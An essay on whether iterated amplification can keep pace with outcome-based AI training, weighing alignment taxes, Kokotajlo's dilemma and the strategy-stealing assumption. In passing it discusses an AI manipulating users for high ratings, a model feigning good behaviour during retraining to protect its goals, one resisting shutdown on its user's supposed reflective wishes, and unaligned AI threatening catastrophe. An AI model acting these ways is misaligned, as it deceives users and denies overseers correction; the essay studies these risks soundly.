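# Can iterated amplification keep pace with unrestricted AI training?

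## What is iterated amplification, and what would it compete with?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor evaluate on their own. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the new model. Paul Christiano developed the idea in essays from 2016 onwards. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned it into a training procedure and tested it on five small algorithmic puzzles.

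Machine learning needs a training signal, a way to evaluate how well a system is doing so that it can improve. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that a program can supply this signal for some tasks, for instance by counting the score in a game of Go. For many others, a person can supply it by labelling an image or rating what a system did. But no single person can manage every detail of a large computer network's security, or reliably tell whether a machine has managed it well. Developers then tend to pick a stand-in that is easy to measure, such as the satisfaction users report, and train hard on it. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained this way may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Their method, iterated amplification, is meant to build a training signal for the hard task out of signals for easy ones.

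### One round of training

Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport because both of the usual training signals are poor there. A model could learn to copy human judgments of such designs, but those may be far from optimal. It could instead learn from how transit systems turned out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years.

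Under amplification, a human breaks the question of which design is better into smaller ones: which design serves its users better, what each costs in total, and what could go wrong with each. A copy of the current model answers each subquestion. The copies can run one after another, so a later question can build on an earlier answer. The human then reads the answers and reaches a verdict, which requires deciding how to weigh a benefit to one group of riders against a harm to another, and how much risk the city should accept. Human values enter the training through these decisions.

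The person who splits the question and combines the answers is the *overseer*. A model that has learned to imitate that person can also fill the role, and in the 2018 design it did most of the splitting and combining. The overseer and the copies together form the *amplified system*. This system is slow because every question requires several calls to the model on top of the overseer's effort. The training process therefore keeps the question and the final answer, and a new model learns to produce the answer directly from the question. This step is *distillation*, and its product is the *distilled model*. Amplification followed by distillation makes one *round*, although the 2018 implementation ran the steps at the same time, so its rounds were not clearly separated.

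The distilled model is trained only on the question and the overseer's final answer, not the subquestions, so it may reach that answer by a quite different path. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole, which the distilled model is free to do.

In the next round, the overseer can ask the same subquestions and get better answers. The copy that receives the question about cost has now learned to answer roughly as a human would after asking separately about construction, maintenance and disruption during the works. The process can start with an untrained model. In the 2018 design, the model at first answers at random, so the human gets no help and answers only the simplest questions. The model learns those answers, and the human can then use them to answer slightly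 harder questions, and so on.

Distillation lets a model stand in for many people even though each round splits questions only one level deep. Suppose the overseer always asks three subquestions and distillation loses nothing. The first distilled model then stands in for one human working alone, the second for a human with three helpers (four people), the third for 13 people, and the tenth for 29,524. Real distillation loses something, so these figures are a best case.

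Without a limit on the number of rounds, the tree becomes what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a human who can put subquestions to other humans, each of whom can do the same, without end. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification. A human who can consult HCH gives the same answers as HCH, so another round changes nothing. Nobody can build HCH, since reaching it by imitation would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, but it matters because it sets a ceiling on what a model trained this way can do. If trees of humans cannot reproduce flashes of insight, to take Hubinger's example, and the work people want from advanced AI needs them, a model trained to imitate those trees will fall short however well the training goes.

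Progress from round to round rests on the assumption that a human coordinating several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues say the signal is still useful even if ten copies together do just "10% better" than one would. OpenAI also assumed that a human given a piece of a task can identify its smaller components, and that a human can do the smallest pieces unaided. In 2018 the support for these assumptions was mostly an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform the individuals in them. No humans took part in the experiments, and a hand-written program acted as the overseer.

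### Imitation and approval

A distilled model can learn from the amplified system in two ways. It can learn to imitate the system's answers, or it can be trained on approval, where it proposes an answer, the amplified system scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a text from Christiano's blog, gives a reason. In its example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, while a robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can copy the person's failures almost perfectly. The robot's best imitation, by several natural measures of similarity, is to fail every time. Its owner wants it to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but the person never demonstrated that. The same problem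 would arise wherever an amplified system can do things that the distilled model cannot match exactly.

The choice between imitation and approval affects how efficient training is and which ideas the model can find. Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so approval may provide more information for the same effort and make training more efficient. Hubinger notes that imitation could be efficient too if a strong language model measured how far one answer is from another. He adds that a model trained for approval might find ideas that no human in the tree would have had. It might also find ideas that sound convincing but are useless, and if they take years to fail, the method will look more capable than it is. The limit of approval-based training is generally not HCH, because every level of the tree contains models that try to please their judges. The distinction between the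 two forms is less sharp than this suggests. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) frames the approval version as a search for the answer that the amplified overseer would approve of most. An overseer under imitation could run the same search unless instructed not to. If it did, much of the difference in safety and in the ideas the model can find would disappear.

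### The rival in late 2026

Developers build today's strongest models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code, and so picks up language, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

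A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't necessarily make it useful, so developers then train it on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, or another model compares them using written guidelines, and the model being trained learns to give the kind of answer that gets chosen. The data for Opus 5 include such preferences, for use in reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In preference training, the score is an estimate of what people would like. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can do the scoring. The model writes out many attempts, the program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right result. Software works similarly, with automatic tests in place of the known answer. Training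 on results in this way is called *outcome-based reinforcement learning*. The reward depends only on the result, so nobody has to read or understand the steps that led to it. In its documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes its reasoning models as trained through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, with a long internal chain of thought.

This recipe has become very strong. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the company's new flagship model as the product of research across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reported that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported this figure itself, but it gives an idea of what a competing method would have to match.

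Unrestricted training also includes safety work. Anthropic aims the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and OpenAI reports alignment improvements in Astra that range from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. "Unrestricted" therefore means that developers may use any training signal that makes the model more capable, including one that only checks results. Iterated amplification would limit that choice, because the signal for a hard task would have to come from an overseer who built up a judgment of it from smaller judgments.

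### Why the comparison is difficult

In 2018, iterated amplification had different competition than it does now. When Christiano and colleagues wrote, most machine learning was either supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, or reinforcement learning with a reward that programmers had scripted. They described reinforcement learning from human judgments as only beginning. They compared their method with supervised learning on the correct answers, and they trained their model from scratch.

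A developer who tried iterated amplification now would surely start from a pretrained model, which can already answer many questions and suggest subquestions. This helps amplification, but it helps unrestricted training at least as much, because a model that learns to reason at length can split a problem in its chain of thought without a human showing it how. Ordinary training therefore now provides part of what amplification was supposed to add.

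A fair test is also hard to design, because the two methods are strongest on different tasks. Outcome-based training works best where a program can check the result. Christiano and colleagues conceded that with an external measure of quality, no human would need to propose a decomposition, and an AI could search for whatever worked best. Comparing the methods on mathematics problems with known answers would therefore test iterated amplification on work for which its inventors never thought it necessary. Transit design would suit it better, but there is no agreed way to judge which method produced the better design.

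Competing training methods have begun to use parts of iterated amplification. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model splits each training question into subquestions, which serve as hints when the model in training cannot reach the correct answer by itself. Here decomposition supports the check on results, whereas in iterated amplification it replaces that check. *SAGE-32B* (2026) reports a pipeline with a similar name, "Distillation and Amplification", which uses five million synthetic examples of a model working through multi-step tasks with software tools. But those examples come from a larger teacher model, DeepSeek, and not from a human who coordinates copies of the student, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model can improve by the method Christiano had in mind.

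Nobody appears to have published a run of the full scheme at frontier scale, the scale of the largest current models. Two searches of the preprint archive arXiv on 4 December 2026 found none among 15 results, but that is a small search, and a laboratory could have done such a run without announcing it. The literature also suggests that there has been no such run. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), a paper on how a weak model can check the work of a stronger one, refers to iterated amplification and its relatives as theoretical models, which later researchers studied in practice with human overseers or substitutes for them.

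Some of that later work tested decomposition without distillation. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), people wrote decompositions for questions about scientific papers, ran them as programs that call a language model, and corrected them where they went wrong. The paper left distillation to future work, as one way to bring the cost of complex decompositions closer to that of asking a model for the answer directly. Any estimate of what the whole scheme would cost compared with a model like Astra has to rely on partial tests like this one, the toy experiments of 2018, and argument.

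## What would count as keeping pace?

A safe training method can fall behind by producing a strong model at ten times the price, a cheap model that cannot do the work people want, or the right model three years late. The people who argued about iterated amplification between 2017 and 2022 used different standards for keeping pace, and a result that meets one standard can fail another.

### The training and the product

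Hubinger called competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and split it in two. A method has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if, supposing the method works, the finished model could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

A safe method is training-competitive if a laboratory that is ahead of its rivals can use it and still keep some of its lead, even if the method takes more resources than the alternative. A laboratory two years ahead could therefore use a method that would erase a two-month lead. Performance competitiveness depends on what people want AI to do. A model that reasons very well but cannot control a robot arm fails this test only if people mostly want AI for controlling robot arms.

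The two standards differ because a developer can't always fix a weak model by spending more on training. Most training setups level off. The playing strength of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, flattened out after a while, and a developer who reaches such a plateau needs a better method. The standards also differ because training is largely a one-time expense, while users encounter a shortfall in performance every time they use the model.

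Hubinger applied both standards to the imitative form of the scheme. He thought its training competitiveness depends on whether imitation gives a rich enough signal for a model to learn a lot from few examples. He considered it likely that imitating human language (with images and video included) would be competitive for highly cognitive tasks such as general-purpose decision-making, but he did not expect the same for fine motor control. This seems plausible, because people can write down far more of how they reach a decision than of how they catch a ball. On his view, the scheme should be training competitive if the main economic uses of advanced AI are cognitive.

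His verdict on performance was also conditional. The scheme passes if a human can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones. Only the kind of trained people developers would collect data from need to be able to do this.

Hubinger sounded less sure in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*. He said that nobody really knows how training competitive the scheme would be, though the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which also learned by imitating text, gave him some optimism. He also wondered whether a model trained by imitation would learn to pursue long-term goals effectively, especially if its developers selected for models that ignore the later consequences of their answers, as he favoured doing to guard against deception. The worry about long-term goals probably matters more today than the one about motor control,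 because developers now train models to carry out long tasks on their own.

His version of the scheme also requires a human, helped by an earlier model, to inspect each new model for signs of deception before training continues. If the models are too opaque to pass this inspection, training stalls, even if imitation works well.

### Price and date

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, made a different distinction in a footnote to *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019). A safe method is *resource-competitive* if it produces a system as powerful as the unsafe one for about the same price, and *date-competitive* if that system is available at about the same time. A method can be one without the other. Developers might know how to build a safe system as powerful as the unsafe one but have to pay far more for it. Kokotajlo worried more about the opposite case, in which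 the safe system eventually costs no more, but only after a dangerous period when people can build the unsafe kind and nobody knows how to build the safe kind.

A few months later, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separated performance, cost and date, and argued that their importance depends on the kind of race. If AI systems start to improve themselves very quickly once they reach some level, a project whose system takes 100 days longer to build would lose, even if that system is twice as capable and half as expensive. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually over several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and the designs with the best combination of price and quality win. In a decade-long struggle between a few powerful factions, the quality of each side's AI advisers would matter most, and their price much less.

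He rated iterated amplification as "decently date-competitive" and weaker on cost and performance, but warned that these ratings were only quick impressions. He thought the extra cost would be a minor problem in the fast scenario, because the first project able to build such a system could probably attract enough money, for instance by being nationalised.

In the discussion under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, Hubinger replied that his training competitiveness roughly covers cost and date together. Christiano preferred a single number, the percentage of extra spending a method needs to match its rival, because he argued that developers can usually trade performance against money. Kokotajlo answered that the exchange rate varies too much. In a gradual economic takeover, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter, while in the struggle between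 factions it might be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth.

Christiano also corrected Kokotajlo's impression that iterated amplification gives up on competing on cost. He wrote that the goal was to match unsafe systems on both cost and performance, with an overhead of about 10%. He thought the best implementation at the time was neither competitive nor safe at scale. When the goal would be reached depended on how fast researchers worked out how to do it.

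Nobody has measured the delay, and guesses about it can be very pessimistic. One commenter in an online debate about the scheme estimated how much longer OpenAI would take to build a human-level general AI if, instead of building it as fast as it could, it had to use a narrow version of iterated amplification, with distillation by supervised learning that people could trust to be safe. The commenter gave a 5% chance that the safe route would take at most twice as long, 30% that it would take at most ten times as long, and 60% that it would take at most a hundred times as long. The commenter based these guesses on a general expectation that a restricted search for good models does much worse than an unrestricted one, and knew of no strong evidence either way.

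### Kokotajlo's dilemma

*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* mainly argues that a safety method built on current techniques has to give up either competitiveness or safety. The field calls such methods "prosaic", meaning that they adapt today's machine learning instead of waiting for a deeper theory of intelligence. Iterated amplification is one such method, and so is debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge.

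Kokotajlo conjectured that the most advanced AI will come from the best algorithms, trained on the best objectives in the best environments or on the best data, and that a system lacking any of these will be much weaker. If so, a developer with a safety method has two options.

One way to apply a safety method is to train a model with it from scratch. The developer can use the best algorithms but must use the objective and data the method prescribes, such as imitating an overseer, so the conjecture implies that the model will be uncompetitive. The other way is to train the strongest possible model first and then retrain it with the safety method. Kokotajlo feared that the first stage would produce a model with goals quite different from those its developers wanted. Retraining would have to change those goals, which is hard if the model can behave well during retraining to protect them.

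Hubinger replied that amplification and debate do rest on a bet that training on language alone is enough to be competitive, though their supporters seldom say so. He thought it was a good bet, arguing that language contains enough structure for high-level reasoning and that developers could do without what it lacks if the main purpose of the first very advanced system is to help build the next one.

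Christiano doubted that predicting existing text and copying human demonstrations would be enough, or that the scheme had to depend on them. He imagined training a capable agent and a question-answering system together, rather than in Kokotajlo's two stages, so that every update improves both and the question-answerer learns whatever the agent learns. He expected a question-answerer produced later by retraining to be less capable than the agent and so unable to provide a good reward for it. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft, would have become nearly as strong if it had also had to learn to answer questions. Christiano called this an empirical question and guessed that it would, with a slightly larger model and slightly more training.

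A commenter, John Maxwell, disputed the other side of the dilemma. He argued that a system that only learns to predict text might never become an agent with goals, in which case retraining it would not be so dangerous. Kokotajlo softened his post in response, conceding that the dilemma would not arise if the leading AI were of this kind. In a later update, he wrote that pretrained language models had mostly turned out fine in practice and that he should have doubted this less.

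That concession covers only pretrained models. Today's strongest systems also go through outcome-based reinforcement learning, so the dilemma now arises at that stage. If a developer applies iterated amplification to a model that has only been pretrained, they avoid most of the danger Kokotajlo had in mind, but amplification then has to supply everything the later training would have added. Starting from a finished flagship model keeps those abilities, but also any unwanted goals that the training produced.

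### How fast may the overhead grow?

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. When a participant asked how much overhead would count as doom, he gave the most exact standard that anyone has set for the scheme. He was aiming for *sublinear* overhead, meaning that the extra resources needed, as a proportion of what the unsafe system uses, fall towards zero as AI systems grow. Evidence that the overhead was a constant multiple of the unsafe system's resources, such as 1x or 10x, would qualify for the prize and make him pessimistic, to a degree that depended on the multiple, but it would not doom the approach. He would consider the approach doomed if the overhead grew faster than the resources the unsafe system uses.

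The standard is easy to write down. Let C be the cost of the unsafe system and let the overhead grow as C to some power *a*. The overhead as a share of C then grows as C to the power *a* − 1. It shrinks if *a* is below 1, stays put if *a* is exactly 1, and grows without limit if *a* is above 1. Suppose the overhead is 50% when the rival costs $100 million:

| Overhead grows as | Rival costs $100 million | Rival costs $10 billion | Rival costs $1 trillion |
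|---|---|---|---|
| cost to the power 0.8 | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| cost to the power 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| cost to the power 1.2 | 50% | 126% | 315% |

Even in the favourable case, the developer's overhead rises in absolute terms, from $50 million to about $2 billion in the middle column. At a power of 1.2 it would be $12.6 billion, more than the rival's whole cost. In the favourable case, the overhead reaches the 10% that Christiano named in 2020 only after the rival's cost has grown 3,125-fold.

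This standard is about a trend, so testing a scheme against it means measuring the overhead at two or more scales and hoping that the trend continues. For a developer who has to compete now, the starting level matters as well. A scheme that starts with an overhead of 1,000% and grows at the power 0.8 meets Christiano's standard, yet its overhead is still 158% after a 10,000-fold scale-up. A scheme that starts at 5% and grows at the power 1.2 fails the standard, but its overhead after the same scale-up is 32%. Most developers would choose the second scheme. Christiano acknowledged the importance of the starting level in 2017, when he worked through an example with a total overhead of 20% and said he would be happy with values like that.

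### Which rivals count?

Overhead has to be measured against a particular competing technique. In the prize announcement, Christiano wrote that the long-term goal should be to find, for each powerful AI technique, a counterpart that is aligned (one that tries to do what its users want) and works nearly as well. For the time being, he was looking for counterparts to only two techniques. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewarded attempts without working out in advance what its actions would lead to. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, of which AlphaZero is the best-known example, the system also searches through possible future moves.

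His best-known estimate of success concerns only the first of these. In March 2017 he put the chance at "perhaps as high as 50%" that his basic strategy could eventually train state-of-the-art model-free agents that were *benign*, meaning roughly that they don't work against people's interests. He based the estimate on an informal argument that amplification could lift a model past every level of capability below the best that reinforcement learning reaches. If it failed at any one level, progress would stop there. He thought systems that plan extensively were likely to be an obstacle, so the 50% was not a forecast that iterated amplification would keep pace with AI in general.

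Wei Dai, whose criticisms won half of the prize money, objected that he could not tell which rivals counted. He argued that a strong enough reinforcement learner could learn to reason symbolically and run arbitrary computations, and so could imitate any other kind of AI. Competing with it would then mean competing with every kind of AI. Dai saw no clear line between the thinking the agent had learned to do and the other AI techniques it might run inside itself, if Christiano wanted to count only the former.

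Dai had raised a related complaint about translation. Much of what a skilled translator knows is hard to break into small steps. If the overseer splits the work into pieces small enough to be safe, the translation suffers. With larger pieces, the system may translate well but loses the protection that small pieces were meant to give. A rival system that learns from whole translations doesn't face this tradeoff, and Dai asked whether it was cheating to leave that system out of the comparison.

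Christiano answered that he wanted to match the reinforcement learning algorithm, not everything that an agent trained by it might eventually decide to build or use. As a test, he suggested imagining a trustworthy human in the AI's place. If the human would face the same problem, he considered it outside his scope. He said that learning from human translators raised problems that would exist with or without his scheme.

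This makes sense as a way to divide up research, but it is less helpful to a developer, who has to compete with finished products. A customer choosing between an amplified model and GPT-6 Astra won't care which of Astra's abilities came from the reinforcement learning algorithm and which from other stages of training. To match the product, a safe method needs a counterpart for every stage that adds ability, or has to leave some stages unchanged and show that this is safe. Christiano's narrow target does cover an important part of what amplification has to compete with now, because outcome-based reinforcement learning on language models is close to the model-free kind he had in mind.

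### The alignment tax

These costs are more commonly called the *alignment tax*. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra working time, computation or lost performance involved in making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The tax can range from zero, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Christiano made the term popular. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* explains that Christiano distinguished two responses, getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it through technical work. Iterated amplification is an attempt at the second.

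Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A *performance tax* is any ability a model loses through alignment. A *development tax* is the money and effort spent aligning it, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time needed to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

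These correspond fairly well to Kokotajlo's performance, cost and date, and Kokotajlo later wrote that he liked Leike's version somewhat better than his own. They differ most on time. Leike measures time from when the pretrained model is ready, which leaves out the research needed to invent the method. Kokotajlo's measure includes that research, which has already taken ten years for iterated amplification.

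Leike suggested measuring the performance tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs per use to match the unaligned model. If it always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He put the tax at 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but by the same rule it should be 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra. A distilled model ideally has no performance tax. If distillation loses quality, making up for the loss takes extra computation on every question.

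According to Leike, most of the cost of developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, did not depend on the model's size. A fixed cost like this easily meets Christiano's standard because it becomes a smaller share of the total as models grow. It is much less clear whether the cost of the overseer's work in iterated amplification is also fixed, since larger models take on harder questions.

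How much tax is tolerable depends on who pays it. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a model that is 10% cheaper. Christiano's goal for the scheme was also 10%, but his figure includes the cost of training, which a developer can spread over all its customers.

Leike was far more relaxed about the tax on AI systems that do alignment research, since these don't have to win customers. If such research used computation worth 1% of the cost of developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000% would bring the total to only 11%. Depending on the amount of work, he thought a performance tax of 10x or even 100x could be acceptable, as long as the tax did not rise much with the next generation of systems, because the increases would compound. Delay would still matter. If alignment research fell behind AI capabilities,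 developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike expected to be very hard to coordinate.

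## Why should a safe training method have to keep pace?

The usual reason for wanting a safe training method to match unsafe ones is that safe AI systems may have to share the world with unsafe ones. A weaker system that does what people want could still be very useful. But whoever is best at using money, computers and political power to gain more ends up with most of them, so people who rely on a safe but slow system would gradually lose influence over the future. AI safety researchers call the argument behind this *strategy-stealing*, a name borrowed from game theory.

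### Where the name comes from

In game theory, strategy-stealing is a proof that the player who moves second cannot have a strategy that always wins. It applies to two-player games in which both sides have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had such a strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy as if they had moved second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof only requires that the strategy is available to both players, not that one watches or copies the other. It doesn't work for chess, where having to move can be a disadvantage, or for Go when White gets extra points for moving second, because the rules then treat the two sides differently.

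In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor used symmetry in a similar way for games with many players. Each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, and the shares always add up to one. The shares may depend on a fact that nobody knows, but not on who the players are, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

Suppose 99 of every 100 players belong to one coalition and the rest to another. The large coalition splits into 99 groups, each as big as the small coalition, and each group chooses its actions by the same random procedure the small coalition uses. The 100 groups now differ only in name, so each expects 1% of the prize, and the large coalition expects 99%. In general, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize on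 average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

The groups act independently, so the majority needs no better coordination than the minority already has, but it must know the minority's procedure to copy it. Taylor saw this as a major problem because the best way to gather resources depends on where a group is. The majority would have to copy the minority's method for turning its circumstances into a plan, and it is not obvious how to infer that method from the minority's behaviour. The share of the prize a coalition is guaranteed also rises in steps as the coalition grows. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half the prize.

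### From equal strategies to equal capability

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied this result to a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. If the real world is similar enough to Taylor's game, people can expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. This conclusion depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people of similar size has a counterpart that gains them about as much *flexible influence*.

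Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it. Money and computers are flexible, but a galaxy already turned into paperclips (the field's stock example of a worthless goal) is not. People need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption is therefore partly a bet that a good plan for almost any long-term goal can be turned into a plan for gaining flexible influence. The bet looks safest for gathering resources, since an aligned AI can gather them exactly as an unaligned one would and hold them for people instead.

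People can't match an advanced AI's strategies by themselves, so they need AI systems that find and carry out equally good plans for them. With such systems, the resources people control grow about as fast as those an unaligned AI controls, and people keep roughly the share of the world's resources they started with. If their systems lag behind the unaligned AI, their resources grow more slowly and their share shrinks.

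The damage depends on whether the handicap compounds. Suppose people would otherwise hold 99% of the influence and a rival 1%. If aligned systems get a fixed 10% less out of the same resources, people's share falls only to 98.9%. But if people's resources grow by 50% a year while the rival's double, the rival catches up after about 16 years. Nobody knows the real growth rates, but the comparison suggests that a fixed overhead is much less dangerous than one that slows the improvement of people's systems every year.

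The assumption also makes alignment easier, because an aligned AI only has to gather influence as well as its rivals do and leave people in charge of that influence. It doesn't have to know what is ultimately good. Christiano called this lower target an important part of why he thought people could solve alignment.

A commenter on Hubinger's *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019) doubted that the situation would ever arise, asking why anyone would deploy unaligned AI if developers knew how to build the aligned kind. If they didn't know how, the assumption would be false anyway. The commenter could imagine developers mistaking an unaligned system for an aligned one, or malicious people building AI for their own ends, but considered neither the main worry. But even if developers know how to build aligned AI, some may skip the safe method if it costs much more, and unaligned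 AI could then start with far more than 1%.

### Eleven ways to fail

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. They fall into four rough kinds:

| What goes wrong | Failure | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful tools serve some values better than others | AI alignment | The most important failure |
| | Institutions with agendas of their own | A real problem, but less worrying than AI alignment |
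| People's values change | Drift from one generation to the next | Important in the past, not a priority now |
| | Manipulating the person whom an AI serves | People can defend themselves, at a high social cost |
| | Some ideas persuade more easily than others | More important than human fragility |
| Some strategies suit only one side | Human fragility | A big extra liability |
| | Threats in bargaining | No strong view, possibly a big deal |
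| | Recklessness | Probably not a big deal |
| | AIs coordinate more easily than people | Probably not a big problem |
| The contest is partly about something else | People spend on the present | Probably small, but he was not confident |
| | Influence through simulated worlds | Strange, with no obvious effect |

Only the first failure is directly about how developers train AI. If every very capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would help only people who want paperclips. Iterated amplification is meant to prevent this failure. If it worked but produced weaker models, the failure would remain in a milder form.

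Several of the others could reduce people's influence even if their AI were as capable as the rival's. People have to stay alive to work out what they want and tell their AI. An AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't need people alive, so it could threaten to release an engineered plague. The asymmetry may also favor people, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. A rival could also change people's minds without harming them. If an aligned AI does whatever a particular person wants, anyone who can manipulate that person can redirect the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but Christiano doubted that they would accept this. He also worried that a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win converts more easily than subtler values.

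In bargaining, the side that cares less about disaster has an advantage. Suppose 1% of the world's agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The other 99% can't make the same threat, because they would lose far more by carrying it out. An agent that doesn't mind some risk of catastrophe can also use productive but dangerous technologies that others avoid. Christiano worried less about this kind of recklessness, because he thought it much easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident.

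Finally, people want to enjoy some of their resources now. If an unaligned AI with 1% of resources invests all of its share while people invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence. Christiano considered this a one-time loss that a majority might recover by taxing savers. Wei Dai answered that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of what the universe has to offer.

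After listing ways the assumption could fail, Christiano concluded that it isn't really true but is close enough that people can mostly act as if it were. One reviewer found the list so persuasive that they concluded the assumption is mostly false. This disagreement has limited effect on the need for competitiveness, because most of the failures give unaligned AI an extra advantage, and a weaker aligned AI would make matters worse.

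### Short-term wishes and long-range plans

Dai thought the list left out an obvious failure. Christiano wanted AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that they keep people informed and in control and accept correction. In earlier essays, he had described such systems as serving their users' short-term wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. But an unaligned AI can plan for the very long term. Dai asked how a corrigible AI could match it if the user has to work out which resources will matter later and gets this wrong. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that the AI is getting into better positions, but the only thing they can do about it is hand every move to their own AI that plays purely to win.

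Christiano replied that he meant something much broader by short-term wishes, such as requests to make money while leaving the user in control of it, or to gain influence that the user can direct later. An instruction to start a car company because cars are profitable would be too narrow. The AI should also follow the user's preferences *on reflection*, which are roughly what the user would want, by their own standards, if they understood the situation. A user who understood that rivals were gathering more useful resources would want those resources too, so the AI would serve the user by gathering them. It wouldn't need to spy on its rivals, because it could find good plans by the same methods they use.

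Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term" narrowly when defending safety and broadly when defending competitiveness. Christiano's answer depends on how iterated amplification works. The distillation step could use imitation, approval or learning a user's narrow goals, none of which is supposed to make a model more capable than its overseer. But the AI that people finally deploy learns from a system even smarter than itself, whose judgments about resources should reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about them.

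The amplified system has to know as much about gaining influence as the strongest rival, including anything the rival learned through trial and error and cannot put into words. If an overseer with many copies of a model can't get that knowledge by splitting questions into smaller ones, Dai's objection still holds, however well the AI understands its user.

The appeal to reflection also creates a safety risk. Dai pointed out that an AI might resist being switched off if it believed that the user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano replied that being corrigible is different from satisfying someone's preferences on reflection, and that developers might want to enforce corrigibility even when the two conflict. This would protect users from an AI that misjudges them, but it could also bring back some of the disadvantage Dai had described.

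### An AI that is better at some goals than others

Hubinger's 2019 post used the same term for a property of a single AI system, asking whether it would help everyone equally if people with many different goals each had a copy. He admitted that he had gone back and forth between this idea and Christiano's, which is about competition among all the agents in the world. The two ideas match if most early advanced systems are near copies, as Hubinger expected, because the competitors then all use nearly the same system.

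Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) proposed a way to measure this compatibility. The method ranks everything a system could do by how well each option serves a given goal. If the system does as well as a random choice from the top eighth, it has 3 bits of optimisation power for that goal, since three halvings leave an eighth. A training procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing if the resulting system's optimisation power varies little across the goals people might actually give it.

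The ranking makes hard goals comparable with easy ones. Hubinger's 2019 measure compared the gains on each goal, and a commenter pointed out that it would make any system look biased if the list included an impossible goal, such as building perpetual motion machines.

Hubinger gave the example of a powerful AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at improving the world, he may give it wide powers to increase profit and not notice the harm to his other goals. Competition with companies that use similar systems could also leave him little choice.

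Hubinger wrote in 2020 that existing training procedures were much better at goals that are easy to measure. Outcome-based reinforcement learning probably has the same bias. If a training method should serve hard-to-measure goals equally well, unrestricted training is the method that has to catch up. If iterated amplification served those goals better, that might justify accepting a somewhat weaker model overall.

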